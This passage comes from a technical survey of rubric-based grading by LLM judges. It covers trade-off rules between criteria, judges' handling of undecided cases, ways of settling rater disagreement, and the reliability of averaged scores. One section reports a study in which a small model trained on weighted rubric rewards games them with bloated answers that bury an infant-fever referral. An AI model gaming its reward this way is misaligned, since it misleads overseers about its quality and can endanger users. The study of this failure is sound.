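A revision that seems to keep a rule's meaning can still change verdicts in ways a reader comparing the two versions wouldn't foresee. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended. To test this directly, the author could grade some unclear items before anyone revises the rule, and judges could then grade the same items under the old and new wording. If the judges agree more with each other under the new wording but less with the author, the revision has replaced the author's rule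 with an easier one.

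## What should a rater do when two criteria conflict?

Even when every criterion is clear, a rater may not know which of two answers is better, because each may do better on different criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B recommends one option in a few words.

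| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail |
| Mentions the cost | Pass | Fail |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass |

Two raters could agree on all eight grades and still pick different winners. To prevent this, a rubric needs a trade-off rule, an instruction that determines the winner when criteria conflict.

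### Five trade-off rules

| Rule | How it works | Result for the campus answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each criterion has a weight, and the higher total wins | A wins 0.70 to 0.30 if "two options" and "cost" weigh 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each. B wins by the same margin if the weights are swapped |
| Strict priority | The most important criterion decides, and the next one counts only if there is a tie | B wins if "selects one option" comes first |
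| Veto | An answer that fails a named criterion is out, whatever its other merits | B wins if the word limit is a veto |
| Majority of criteria | The answer that is better on more criteria wins | No winner, at two criteria each |
| Strict Pareto | An answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none | No winner |

With weights, doing well on one criterion can make up for failing another. Strict priority rules this out, since lower criteria only break ties. For pass-or-fail grades, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 have the same effect as strict priority, because each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones.

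A veto differs from strict priority when both answers fail the criterion. If both campus answers were longer than 12 words, a rater applying a veto would reject both, while a rater applying strict priority would treat that criterion as a tie and go on to the next.

A team can also combine rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole score to 0 if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more, and otherwise uses the weighted total. *CARE* (2026) also sets the score to 0 if an answer breaks any hard constraint.

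An answer can miss an "essential" criterion and still earn most of the points if software adds up weighted scores. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define an essential criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response", but an answer that misses an essential criterion with weight 5 and meets five other criteria with weight 2 each would score 10/15, or 0.67.

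### When easy points hide a serious failure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how weighted totals can go wrong in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, using a weighted total of rubric criteria as the reward. The model's score on criteria similar to those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

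The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how each change affected the reward. Naming one more specific item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Grouping the same criteria, so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method also rewrote each group as a single description and added a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids it. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. A drawback of grouping is that one grading mistake can lose the points for a whole group.

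Evidence on the choice of weights is less clear. LLM judges typically give every criterion the same weight, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) derived weights by having a model compare the criteria in pairs, which improved accuracy at predicting preferences by up to 5.79 percent. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) combined the same verdicts in different ways and gained only 0.27 percentage points with one judge and nothing with another. However, its simplest method already weighted criteria by importance, so the two results are compatible. Changing the weights can change the winner only when criteria conflict, so the effect will be small if the criteria agree on most pairs of responses.

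Weights also affect the reliability of the total score. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges on research reports, kappa was 0.48 on the lowest-weight criteria, 0.57 on the middle-weight criteria and 0.53 on the highest-weight criteria. The judges agreed least on the criteria that counted least, so disagreements about those criteria changed the total less than they would have with equal weights.

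### When does a rubric decide the winner?

A rubric's author may know roughly how much each criterion matters without being able to give exact weights. A rater can still decide a case if every weighting the rubric permits gives the same winner.

In the campus example, let t be the combined weight of "two options" and "cost". Answer A's total is t, and answer B's is 1 − t, so A's lead is

t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1

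The lead is +0.40 if t is 0.70 and −0.40 if t is 0.30. A rubric that permits any t from 0.30 to 0.70 doesn't decide the case, because the lead could be positive or negative.

Suppose the author adds that "two options" and "cost" must together carry at least 60 percent of the weight. A's lead is then at least 0.20, so A wins under every permitted weighting. If the minimum were 50 percent, A's smallest possible lead would be 0, which is a tie, so the case would stay undecided.

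Narrowing the range of weights a rubric permits can decide more cases, but it never reverses a case already decided. If the rubric permits all positive weights, a response wins only when it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one.

Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for picking a winner in a case the rubric leaves undecided without stating the extra assumption behind the choice. The winner may be the one people would want, but it doesn't follow from the rubric.

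### Do judges recognize undecided cases?

Pan and colleagues studied conflicts between criteria with TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks, such as deciding whether 66 or 11 is larger. The five pass-or-fail criteria cover correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. In 2,566 pairs, one answer passes every criterion the other passes and at least one more. The two answers have identical grades in 289 pairs, and in the remaining 1,345 the criteria conflict because each answer passes a criterion that the other fails.

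In the main test, the judges saw only a list of which answer was better on each criterion, not the answers themselves. The prompt required them to apply strict Pareto and label conflicts "underdetermined", without using weights, priorities or majority voting. Six open models working without step-by-step reasoning made no errors on the clear cases, but picked a winner in 9 percent (Mistral Small) to 81 percent (GLM-4-9B) of the conflicts.

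Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B. The six models chose the same answer in both orders a total of 577 times. It was always the answer that was better on more criteria, so these choices followed the majority rule that the prompt had forbidden. Many of the other choices came from position bias. In 766 conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked the answer labelled A both times.

Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. Three models judged every possible combination of results on five criteria, several times each. When criteria conflicted, they picked a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgements with reasoning off, but in only 2 with it on. They also got every clear case right with reasoning on, so they weren't simply refusing to choose.

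But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers for 200 conflicts, each in both orders. It never picked a winner when the prompt included the strict Pareto rule, but with no trade-off rule it picked one in 176 of 400 judgements. In 119 of those 176, it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. It picked a winner in 96 percent of conflicts where the criteria split four to one, but in only 5 percent where they split one to one.

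The prompt in that test didn't forbid picking a winner, so doing so was not an error. The prompt also made an explanation optional, and 52 of the 119 responses contained none. Requiring the judge to name its trade-off might therefore lower the figure considerably.

### Same grades, different winners

If a rubric has no rule for trading off criteria, judges may weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and correctness. In cases where two judges had at least 20 stable verdicts on the same qualities and agreed on all of them, they still picked different overall winners 14.5 percent of the time.

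Judges can disagree about whether an answer is correct as well as about which criteria matter most, and a trade-off rule can't settle disagreements about correctness. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9 percent of the comparisons of separate qualities, but on only 66 percent of the comparisons of final-answer correctness.

Listing the criteria doesn't stop judges from using their own weights. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), researchers gave judges five criteria, including correctness, safety and style. The tested models' overall scores correlated perfectly with their style scores but only weakly with their conciseness scores. This shows that the judges didn't weight the five criteria equally, though it doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because the criteria overlap.

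One solution is to have the judge grade each criterion and let software apply the trade-off rule. Pan and colleagues recommend this, and a strict Pareto rule takes only a few lines of code. The verdict will then always follow from the grades, but the grades may be no better. GPT-6.1-sol's average agreement with human criterion grades was 52.2 percent when it graded only the criteria and 51.7 percent when it also gave a verdict.

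### Conflicts between written principles

The same problem occurs in the documents AI companies write to describe how their models should behave. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will "definitely" save 50 percent.

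In one study, three judges assessed whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with the company's published Model Spec. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48 percent of responses, compared with about 36 percent for each of the other two judges.

Two rules in the Spec conflict directly on some of the requests. Under the Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also restrict dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, answering may break the safety rule and refusing may break the rule about intentions. A trade-off rule could specify how serious the possible harm must be before safety takes priority.

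Other disagreements among the judges are about what a single principle means, so they need a definition instead. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because it left out established science. They disagreed about whether leaving something out makes a response inaccurate.

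Disagreement among models can help find such problems. Zhang and colleagues compared responses from five OpenAI models. A majority of the judges found fault with all five responses in 0.7 percent of the scenarios where the responses differed least, and in 9.7 percent of those where they differed most. If very different responses all fail, the Spec may leave no acceptable option. But those requests may also just be harder, so someone has to read each case before changing the Spec.

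Conflicts are common in ordinary training data too. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections of human preferences about chatbot safety. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". At least two principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs.

Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by comparing these results with people's choices. People most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and seldom with being helpful or obedient. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 35 to 53 percent of pairs of principles in the opposite order from people on one dataset, and 16 to 25 percent on the other. A random ranking would reverse about 50 percent.

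No principle won all of its conflicts, but this is weaker evidence against strict priority than it seems. The data combine many people's choices, and some of those people may have treated a principle as absolute even though the group didn't. GPT-4o's mistakes would also make an absolute principle appear to lose sometimes. People went against GPT-4o's reading of the principles in 14 to 29 percent of cases where no principles conflicted. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that people misread or ignored the principles in such cases, but GPT-4o could have misread them as well.

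### The right rule with someone else's grades

A judge can follow a trade-off rule and still pick a winner that people would not. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They selected 23 pairs where the criteria conflicted and all four people agreed on which answer was better on each criterion. They told GPT-6.1-sol to apply strict Pareto, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The model still picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgements, and by its own grades each winner met that condition.

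They then removed the judge and applied the strict Pareto rule to people's own grades. The rule contradicted the person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons, or 0.6 percent. When they replaced the person's own grades with the average grades of the other three people, the rule contradicted that person's preference 780 times, or 28.8 percent.

On a smaller set of comparisons, disagreement was 29.9 percent with one other person's grades and 27.1 percent with the average of three, so averaging was not the cause.

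The 0.6 percent figure probably makes strict Pareto look better than it is, because people gave their criterion grades and their overall preference for the same pair, and someone who preferred answer A may have marked it as better on every criterion. Still, an LLM judge is always a different rater from the user, so a good trade-off rule won't make its verdicts match a particular user's if the two grade the criteria differently.

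### Can a fixed rule misstate what people value?

A fixed trade-off rule, like a default rule, makes verdicts more consistent even if it doesn't match what people value. For example, if the rule always puts safety above usefulness, raters would have to choose a slightly safer answer over a far more useful one.

Pan and colleagues measured this risk on 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare two chatbots on four criteria and pick an overall winner. Strict Pareto decided 78.0 percent of the comparisons. Where people had a clear overall preference, it contradicted them 0.9 percent of the time.

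The researchers then added a partial trade-off rule that let each criterion have any weight from 0.20 to 0.40. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, the criterion favouring B weighs at most 0.40, so A leads by at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and wins. If two criteria favour A, one favours B and the fourth is tied, A's lead can shrink to 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0, so the case stays undecided.

This rule decided another 2.5 percent of the comparisons, and 3.9 percent of those new decisions contradicted human judgments. That is about four times the rate for strict Pareto, but it may be acceptable if a project needs more winners. The disagreement rate for all decisions together was still only 1.0 percent, so a team that checked only the total would miss the higher rate among the new decisions.

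Another version let the criterion for trust, ethics and safety weigh up to 0.55, enough to outweigh the other three combined. Cases where it alone pointed the other way therefore became undecided again. According to the published counts, the majority of criteria had contradicted human judgments in 14 of 225 such cases (6.2 percent), compared with 14 of the 498 other new decisions (2.8 percent).

Strict priority for safety would have done much worse, contradicting people in the other 211 of those 225 cases. The grades record only which chatbot was safer, not whether either was unsafe, so this result doesn't count against a veto on dangerous answers.

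### Learning weights from examples

One way to answer the objection is to infer the weights from people's choices. If someone prefers answer B in the campus example, any weighting that gives A the higher score must be wrong for that person. Each further choice rules out more weightings.

Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 MultiPref raters, inferring each rater's weights from up to four earlier conflicts. For two raters, no set of weights fitted all their choices. The inferred weights decided another 2.3 percent of comparisons, but contradicted the rater in 16 of 106 new decisions with a clear preference (15.1 percent). Evidently, either four examples are too few to determine most people's priorities, or a weighted total is too simple to describe them.

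More labeled examples seem to help. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons of separate qualities fixed and used reference labels to learn new weights for combining them. On new pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved. They also tested four judges with fewer labels. With 32 labels per dataset, the reweighted verdicts of two judges were slightly worse than their original overall verdicts, while 256 labels improved all four by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points.

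Learned weights may not carry over to another task. The preferred answers tended to be longer in one of the datasets and shorter in another, so weights learned on the first would push verdicts on the second in the wrong direction.

### Sending undecided cases to people

The other option is to let the rule decide only clear cases and have people settle the rest. On HUMAINE, a simple majority of criteria picked a winner 26,710 times and contradicted people's overall preference in 487 of those decisions. Votes of two criteria to one, with the fourth tied, made up 2,222 (8.3 percent) of the decisions but 54 percent of the contradictions.

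A model trained to predict errors found almost the same share of errors when it chose 2,222 decisions for review, so counting criteria was enough here. When cases that people had called a tie also counted as errors, the trained model found 32 percent of errors and counting criteria found 24 percent. These are the shares of errors that would reach a reviewer, who might not correct all of them.

A reviewer also needs to know whose priorities to apply. Four people agreed about every criterion in 23 of the MultiPref conflicts, but in 7 of those, at least two of them preferred opposite answers overall. If only one person reviews such a case, the verdict depends on who reviews it.

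## How should disagreements between raters be settled?

Most projects need one final grade per item, so when raters disagree, someone has to turn several grades into one. Suppose three people score a chatbot's reply 2, 4 and 4 out of 5. The final grade depends on the method:

| Method | How it works | Final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all the grades | 3.33 |
| Median | Take the middle grade | 4 |
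| Majority vote | Take the grade that more than half the raters gave | 4 |
| Unanimity | Accept a grade only if all raters gave it | None |
| Third rater, average of all three | A third person grades only if the first two disagree | 3.33 if the first two gave 2 and 4, or 4 if both gave 4 |
| Third rater, outlier dropped | Average the third grade with the closer of the first two | 4 |
| Expert | An expert's grade replaces the others | Whatever the expert gives |
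| Discussion | The raters talk until they agree | Probably between 2 and 4 |

With a pass mark of 3.5, the reply fails by the mean and passes by the median. Which result is better depends on why one rater gave a 2. If that rater misread the reply, it makes sense to use the median, which ignores the grade. But if the rater looked up a date and found that the chatbot had got it wrong, using the median discards the only well-informed grade. The grades are the same in both cases, so someone has to read the raters' reasons.

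The kind of grade also limits which methods raters can use to settle a disagreement. Taking the mean assumes equal steps between scores, while taking the median requires only that the scores have an order. For unordered categories, only voting, an expert's decision or discussion will work.

For pass-or-fail grades, the rule determines which errors become more common. Suppose three raters make independent mistakes and each is right on 80 percent of both good and bad answers:

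| Rule | Good answers passed | Bad answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Majority vote | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Pass only if all three pass it | 51 percent | 99 percent |

Requiring unanimity to pass an answer makes sense if passing a bad answer is much worse than failing a good one. Majority voting helps only on items that raters usually get right. If three raters independently judge a trick question and each has a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is right only 35 percent of the time.

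### What essay marking shows

Testing agencies have long had to settle such disagreements, because a student can receive only one score. *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability* (Johnson, Penny and Gordon, 2000) compared four common methods from a national survey of agencies. It applied them to essays that raters had scored with an analytic rubric. Some methods gave more reliable final scores than others, but some of that reliability may have been artificial. The choice of method could also change the percentage of essays that passed.

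Dropping the outlying grade can inflate measured reliability. Suppose two raters toss a coin for every pass-or-fail grade, and a third rater tosses a coin whenever they disagree. The third grade always matches one of the first two. Dropping the unmatched grade leaves every essay with two matching grades, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1. But if three other raters repeated the process, their final grades would match the first group's only half the time.

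An agency also has to decide which disagreements need another reading. Hill (2001) examined this question in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays* for Pennsylvania's state test, where raters scored each essay on five separate qualities. One rule is to reread an essay if the raters disagree on any of the five. If they agreed exactly on 70 percent of essays for each quality, and disagreements on different qualities were independent, 83 percent of essays would need rereading. If only gaps of more than one point counted, and these occurred 2 percent of the time on each quality, about 10 percent of essays would need rereading. In practice both rereading rates would probably be lower, because disagreements tend to cluster on the same essays.

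No rule for settling disagreements catches the errors that two raters share. The table shows two pairs of raters, in which each rater grades 80 of 100 items correctly. An expert who is always right settles each pair's disagreements.

| | Independent raters | Raters who share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| They disagree | 32 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| Correct after the expert's decisions | 96 | 85 |

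The second pair agrees more often and needs less adjudication, but its final grades are worse. To find errors that both raters made, the expert also needs to grade a random sample of the items they agreed on.

Many projects grade only some of their items twice. *The Quest for Consistency*, by the scoring company Measurement Inc., warns that settling disagreements on those items alone can be unfair, because fair scoring requires treating all test takers alike. Two identical replies could get different final grades because only one was selected for a second grading. A team can avoid this by using the second grades only to measure agreement. If the second grades show a systematic error, the team can regrade every item that error might affect.

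### Does discussion help?

*Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment* notes that discussion is popular where resources are limited, because it doesn't need a third rater. It adds that questions remain about how discussion affects what the scores mean.

Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but a confident or senior rater may also win an argument without being right, and you can't tell from the agreed grade which happened.

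Suppose two raters discuss 40 disputed essays, and the agreed score matches rater A's original score on 30 of them. This could mean A dominates the discussion, or that A is the better rater. An expert could help distinguish the two by scoring the same essays without seeing the earlier scores. If the expert sides with A on about 30 essays, B was right to give way so often, but if the expert sides with A on only 20, A probably has too much influence. The expert's scores would also show whether the agreed scores are more accurate than a simple average of the original ones.

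### How much does averaging help?

Exam boards in England often have one person mark each essay, and critics say that such marks may be unreliable, according to Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. One remedy is to average several raters' scores. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

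Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater, measured as the correlation between two raters' scores. If r is 0.50, the mean of three raters' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.50 / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75.

The formula follows from splitting a score into quality and error. A reliability of 0.50 means that real differences in quality and raters' errors contribute equally to the variance, say 1 each. Averaging three raters leaves the quality variance at 1 but cuts the error variance to 1/3, if the errors are independent. Quality then accounts for 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 of the variance in the averaged score.

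| Raters averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the mean | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Each extra rater adds less than the one before.

LLM judges' errors may not be independent, because developers train the judges on overlapping data and by similar methods. Suppose quality and error contribute equally to the variance of each judge's scores, and half of the error variance comes from a bias that all the judges share, such as a liking for long answers. Averaging three judges reduces only the other half, so quality makes up 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5/3) = 0.60 of the variance in the average score. Even with unlimited judges, it would make up only 0.67.

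The team wouldn't notice this from the judges' scores. The shared bias raises the correlation between any two judges to 0.75, so the formula gives 0.90 for the mean of three. That figure correctly predicts how well three more judges with the same bias would reproduce the scores, but it greatly overstates how well the scores measure quality.

Using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues compared judges' scores for medical advice in three Indian languages. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies.

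### Measure agreement before adjudication

After adjudication, every item has one grade, so there is no disagreement left to measure. In Im's tau2-bench study, the annotators still disagreed about policy compliance on 31 of 120 episodes when they began adjudicating, but agreement calculated from the settled grades would be 100 percent.

Agreement figures have to come from grades that raters gave alone, before any discussion. If a third rater saw only the disputed items, that rater's grades need separate treatment. Including those grades in the calculation gives the disputed items extra weight and can change alpha even though the original raters' grades haven't changed.

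A published record for each item could look like this:

| Item | Rater A | Rater B | Third rater | Final grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 17 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | A overlooked the second paragraph |
| Reply 18 | 3 | 3 | – | 3 | No disagreement |

Along with the grades, readers need to know how disagreements were settled, how many items this affected, and whether the third rater saw the earlier grades. A third rater who sees a 2 and a 4 may be drawn towards a 3, so a blind third reading provides more independent evidence. But an adjudicator who reads both raters' reasons can spot a mistake more easily.

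The agreement between raters A and B doesn't show how reliable the final grades are. To measure that, a second team can repeat the whole process, including adjudication, on a sample of the items.

### When a majority exists only for easy items

Some methods leave items without a final grade, which can make the remaining grades look better than they are. Han and Kim had five judges score news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and compared two ways of combining the scores. Taking the mean produced a score for all 1,280 ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.501 against expert scores. Requiring a majority, meaning the same score from at least three judges, produced a score for only 974, with a tau of 0.550.

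The higher figure doesn't show that majority voting works better, because it leaves out the 306 ratings on which the judges were most divided, and these were probably harder to score. As with abstentions, leaving out hard items can raise a score without improving any verdict. Han and Kim therefore mark their two figures as not comparable. A fair test would calculate the mean's tau on the same 974 ratings.

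In the casual dialogues, 1,646 of 1,728 ratings had a majority score, but that score had a correlation of 0.679 with people's ratings, compared with 0.730 for the mean. This may be because a majority vote discards information. For example, scores of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5 and scores of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 both become a 3, while their means are 3.6 and 2.4.

Leaving out cases can also affect the human grades used as the standard. For medical conversations, Han and Kim excluded cases where the physicians' votes were tied, which left about 650 of 799. Their results therefore describe how well judges do when physicians mostly agree.

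### Why an averaged reference flatters a judge

Researchers often measure how well an LLM judge agrees with the average of several people's scores, then compare that with how well two individuals agree. This favours the judge because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average, which makes it easier to match than one person's scores.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the effect on 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people. One criterion was task quality, which covers requirements that raters can verify. The table shows average correlations for five judges and for people. The correlations in the middle row are the cosines of the angles they reported.

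| Compared with | Judge | Person |
|---|---|---|
| One other person | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| The mean of two other people | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| The mean of all three people | 0.519 | No fair figure |

In each row with a fair comparison, the judges do about 12 percent worse than people. A researcher who compared 0.519 with 0.474 would instead conclude that the judges had outperformed people. The last row has no fair figure for people because each person's scores are part of the mean.

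Averaging alone explains the rise from 0.418 to 0.519. If people's scores are equally spread out, the expected correlation with the mean of k people is

judge's correlation with one person × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation between people))

Here that is 0.418 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.474)) = 0.519, exactly the observed value.

The fair way to compare the judge with human raters is to leave out one person at a time, as the alternative annotator test does, and correlate both the judge's scores and that person's scores with the average of the other people's scores.

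Mukherjee and colleagues also used this method to test panels of judges. The next table again shows their angles as correlations. The figures for an unlimited panel are projections from panels of one to five judges.

| Criterion | One judge | Mean of five judges | Unlimited judges | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
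| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Averaging the judges' scores helped on every criterion, and on task quality the panel did better than a single person. On the other two criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of such judges, however large, would match a person. That conclusion is uncertain for hallucinations because it depends on a projected gap of about 0.01. But the comparison with a held-out person gives the panel an advantage, because it compares the average of several judges with one individual.

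### A judge that seems to beat people

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that answer financial questions, reports a case where the judge appears more reliable than people. On the quality of final answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the average of two annotators at 0.720, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.567. The judge's agreement was lower than the annotators' on the other two criteria checked: 0.631 against 0.709 for the relevance of the agent's steps, and 0.857 against 0.979 for their logical order.

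Cao and colleagues attribute the first result to the averaged reference. In two of the three pairs of annotators, one person's scores for answer quality were 0.8 points higher on average than the other's. A judge scoring halfway between them would differ from each person by 0.4 points on average but would match their mean. The two figures are also different statistics, a weighted kappa for the judge and Krippendorff's alpha for people. A fair comparison would use the same statistic to measure how well the judge and annotator B each agree with annotator A, then swap the annotators.

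Each pair of annotators in this study also scored a different AI model, a problem that averaging can't fix. On answer quality, GPT-5.4 averaged 2.8 and Qwen 3.5 averaged 2.5. But the stricter of GPT-5.4's two annotators gave it 2.4, and the more lenient of Qwen's gave it 2.9, so using only those two annotators would have reversed the ranking. Having the same people score both models would separate the models' quality from the annotators' strictness.

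### Keeping all the grades

A single label hides how much the raters disagreed. Grades of 2, 4, 4 and 3, 3, 4 have the same mean, but only the first set suggests that someone may have found a serious fault. The median can hide this too, since it is 4 for both 2, 4, 4 and 4, 4, 4.

The choice can also change which judge looks better. Suppose six of ten people pass a reply and four fail it. Judge A passes it every time, and judge B passes it in 60 percent of runs. Scored against the majority label, A is always right and B is right 60 percent of the time. But B's pass rate matches the human split, while A's is 40 points too high. A is better for making a yes-or-no decision, and B is better for predicting how often readers will object.

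Keeping every grade lets a team calculate a mean or majority later without losing the individual grades, which can't be recovered from a final label. However, the spread of grades mixes mistakes with real differences of opinion, and it doesn't show whether a rater also considered another grade reasonable, which response sets record. A small group of raters can also agree by chance. If 60 percent of people would pass a reply, three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 28 percent of the time, so three matching grades are only weak evidence that people in general agree.

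## Does more agreement among judges mean more agreement with people?

Human labels are the expensive part of testing a rubric, so a team might look for faults using judges alone. Several judges grade the same items, a program finds the clauses they disagree on, and a language model rewrites those clauses. This assumes that judges disagree because a clause has more than one reading. If clearer clauses also made the judges agree more with people, a team could repair a rubric very cheaply. Han and Kim tested this idea with 129,770 judge requests, which cost $237.

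### Rewriting the clauses that split the judges

Han and Kim used five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation, which covered news summaries (from the SummEval dataset), medical conversations (HealthBench) and casual dialogues (USR). The procedure had five steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the rubrics for summaries and dialogues into separate clauses. With HealthBench's 34 criteria, this made 75 clauses.
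2. On a fifth of the data, each judge marked every clause as pass, fail or not applicable and gave a short reason.
3. A program counted how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts on each clause. It then picked the most disputed clauses, up to half of those in a rubric and never more than five.
4. The editor rewrote each of these clauses once, after reading the disputed items and the judges' reasons. Some of the new clauses also came with examples that all five judges had passed or failed.
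5. The judges graded the rest of the data with the original and the edited rubrics.

Only the final comparison used human labels. Each version of the rubrics had 23 rewritten clauses. For the control version, the same editor rewrote clauses drawn at random from those the program had not picked. Without this control, a rise in agreement might only show that almost any edit helps.

The table shows the results, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The measure of agreement with people is Kendall's tau for the summaries, a rank correlation for the dialogues, and, for the medical conversations, an accuracy score that gives passes and fails equal weight.

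| | Alpha among judges, edited minus original | Agreement with people, edited minus original | Alpha among judges, edited minus random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| Casual dialogues | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

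Han and Kim had decided to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Only the change on the summaries met that standard. The drop in agreement with physicians on the medical conversations was not significant after correction for nine tests.

On the summaries, the judges' disagreements pointed to clauses that they read differently. Rewriting those clauses raised alpha from 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting random ones left it at 0.57. But the judges agreed with the experts no more than before. In all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones, by 0.007 to 0.022, although every interval for the difference included zero. More of the random edits came with examples (16 of 23, against 12 of 23), which may have helped.

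The other two datasets are weaker tests of the idea. The program picked only five of the 34 medical criteria to rewrite, and none of the rewrites included examples. Those five criteria applied to 15 percent of the graded cases and did not include the negated criterion that Claude Haiku had misread. Before any editing, the judges already agreed well on several of the dialogue criteria.

For the summaries, average kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.76 among the three Claude judges and from 0.58 to 0.65 among three small judges from different companies (one of them Claude Haiku). These results give little support to the explanation that agreement rose because the editor and three of the judges are Claude models, which might all understand Claude's wording in the same way.

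Two other limits matter more. The editor rewrote each clause only once, and repeated editing might work better. Han and Kim also didn't run an equivalence test to check whether any change was too small to matter, so they can't conclude that agreement with the experts stayed the same. Still, the interval makes a gain in tau of more than about 0.02 unlikely.

### Agreeing on the wrong reading

Disagreement among judges can show that a criterion has two readings without showing which one people intended. Suppose several judges grade 100 replies on the criterion "gives a reason". Eighty replies are clear cases, and 20 give a false reason. The people who labelled the replies counted only true reasons, but the criterion doesn't specify this, so the judges grade those 20 at random.

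| Wording | Judges agree with each other | Judges agree with people |
|---|---|---|
| "Gives a reason" | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| "Gives a true reason" | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| "Gives a reason, whether true or false" | 100 percent | 80 percent |

The judges agree perfectly under either rewrite. An editor who doesn't know how the people read the clause might choose the right rewrite half the time. Over many such clauses, agreement among judges would then rise from 90 to 100 percent, while agreement with people would stay at 90 percent on average.

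Han and Kim suggest this explanation for their result on the summaries. They didn't check which reading the editor chose for each clause, so the explanation fits the data but is untested. If clumsy wording had merely confused the judges, clearer wording should have raised both kinds of agreement.

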